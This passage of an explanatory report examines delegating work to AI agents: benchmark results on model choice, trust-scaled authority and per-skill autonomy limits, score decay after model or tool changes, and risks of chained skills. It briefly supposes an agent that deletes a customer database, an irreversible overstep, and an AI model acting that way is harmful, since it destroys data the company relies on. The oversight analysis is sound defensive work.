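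Better choices of model did not lead to better work. Across 23,375 task attempts, each kind of profile left average quality within about one percentage point of the average without profiles, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One reason is that the agents seldom delegated. When given only the models' names, they delegated 0.41 times per task on the research questions and 0.02 times per task in customer service, and the profiles made them delegate less.

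Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise quality by 15 to 31 points, which they call an optimistic upper limit. The estimate assumes that the best-rated model takes over the entire task and succeeds as often as it did on the profiling tasks. Those ratings come from small samples, so the top one is probably partly luck. DecisionBench therefore shows that profiles made from trajectories can change which model an agent delegates to, but gives no evidence yet that they improve the result.

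### Matching authority to the evidence

A company can also limit how much an agent may do. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguish reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, which depends on who is delegating and what is at stake. An agent with a good record can still fall short of a particular task's requirements.

One proposal is to give agents more authority as they earn trust. An agent with little evidence behind it would have a spending limit and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong record would work with little intervention. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for the current task and would lose it if its reputation suddenly dropped. Some small, routine tasks would not use these arrangements because the overhead would exceed the task's value.

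Two of their recommendations would change the results in the decision example. The first is to delegate only work whose result someone can verify, and to divide a task further if its result is too hard to check. If better verification raised the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 95% at the same cost, reviewed delegation would be worthwhile above a 52% success rate instead of 75%. The second is to be stricter with actions that nobody can undo. If the company could reverse most of the damage, so that a failure cost 10 instead of 90, even unreviewed delegation would be worthwhile above a 50% success rate. Making work easier to check or undo may therefore be more practical than finding a more reliable agent.

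In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose setting autonomy separately for each skill. A company would keep its procedures, policies and skills as text files that both people and agents read. Each skill's file would record its level of trust, which AI agents could not edit. Version control would record every change, and the system would enforce each skill's limits when an agent acts on outside software, such as the accounts or the customer database.

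Separate levels make sense because the same agent may be dependable with one skill and erratic with another. In the decision example, a company could block a skill below 75%, require review between 75% and 96%, and allow unreviewed use above 96%. The file should also name the model and harness, since the level applies only to the tested configuration.

Both papers propose designs without showing that they improve delegation. Larsen and Moghaddam say that nobody has shown their architecture to outperform the alternatives, and they outline an experiment to test whether it does. The GRASP and DecisionBench studies tested related ideas, but not whether raising or lowering an agent's authority based on its record prevents serious failures.

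### When a score stops being a good guide

A score can expire when the model changes, even if the skills stay exactly the same. Moll and colleagues showed this by having one model use a library that GRASP had built with another. These are pass rates on MedAgentBench:

| Model that produced the library | Used by gpt-oss-120b | Used by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6% | 45.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8% | 72.4% |
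| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% | 85.4% |

Every library still helped, but by very different amounts. The libraries' ranking also depended on the tasks. On task types absent from the practice set, gpt-oss-120b did better with GPT-5.4's library (77.8%) than with its own (56.3%).

Skills can lose their benefit when the interface changes. When gpt-oss-120b used its MedAgentBench skill library on another medical benchmark with different tools, its pass rate was 47.2%, compared with 51.5% without skills. The skills described tool calls in a format that the new benchmark didn't accept. A harness update that renames a tool could cause the same problem.

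A new version of the model, harness or skill should therefore trigger a new test. Even a small test can detect a large drop in the success rate. Suppose a company runs 20 tasks after each update and investigates if three or more fail. If the true success rate has fallen from 95% to 80%, the company will investigate 79% of the time. If the rate is still 95%, it will have a false alarm about 8% of the time. Detecting smaller drops reliably takes more runs.

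Once people know which tasks a score is based on, they can raise the score without improving the skill, even if they don't cheat. Moll and colleagues added their admission rule to five other methods for learning from experience. All five then scored 2 to 15 points higher on new tasks of familiar types, but on average no higher on unfamiliar types. Evaluators should keep some tasks private and replace them from time to time.

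Choosing the skill with the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose ten skills all give a true success rate of 70%, and an evaluator tests each with one run on 40 tasks. The highest of the ten scores will be about 81% on average, by luck alone. In the decision example, 81% would justify delegation with review and 70% would not. The company should test the chosen skill again on new tasks before relying on it.

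An agent can also score well despite a small risk of disaster. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per task of deleting a customer database, at a cost of 10,000. The average loss is 10 per task, as much as a success is worth, yet there is a 74% chance that the deletion never occurs in 300 test runs. Few companies can afford enough runs to rule out such a failure. It is safer to deny the agent permission to delete the database, whatever its pass rate.

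### Chaining skills

Agents often use several skills in sequence, with each step depending on the last. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In the decision example, each step alone would be reliable enough to delegate without review, but the chain would barely justify delegating even with review. For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

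Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If the same inputs are hard at every step, the failures overlap and the chain succeeds more than 77% of the time. It succeeds less often if an earlier step's output passes its own test but makes the next skill fail. For example, the agent might extract a table correctly but put the dates in a format that the next skill parses incorrectly. Testing each skill separately can't detect this, so the evaluator has to run the whole chain.

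Checking between steps can stop an error from spreading. If a reviewer caught 80% of the failures at each step and the agent then corrected them, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole chain would succeed 95% of the time. But five reviews at 3 each would cost 15, more than the 10 that a success is worth. A company would need cheaper automatic checks for most steps and could save human review for the steps where an error would do the most damage.
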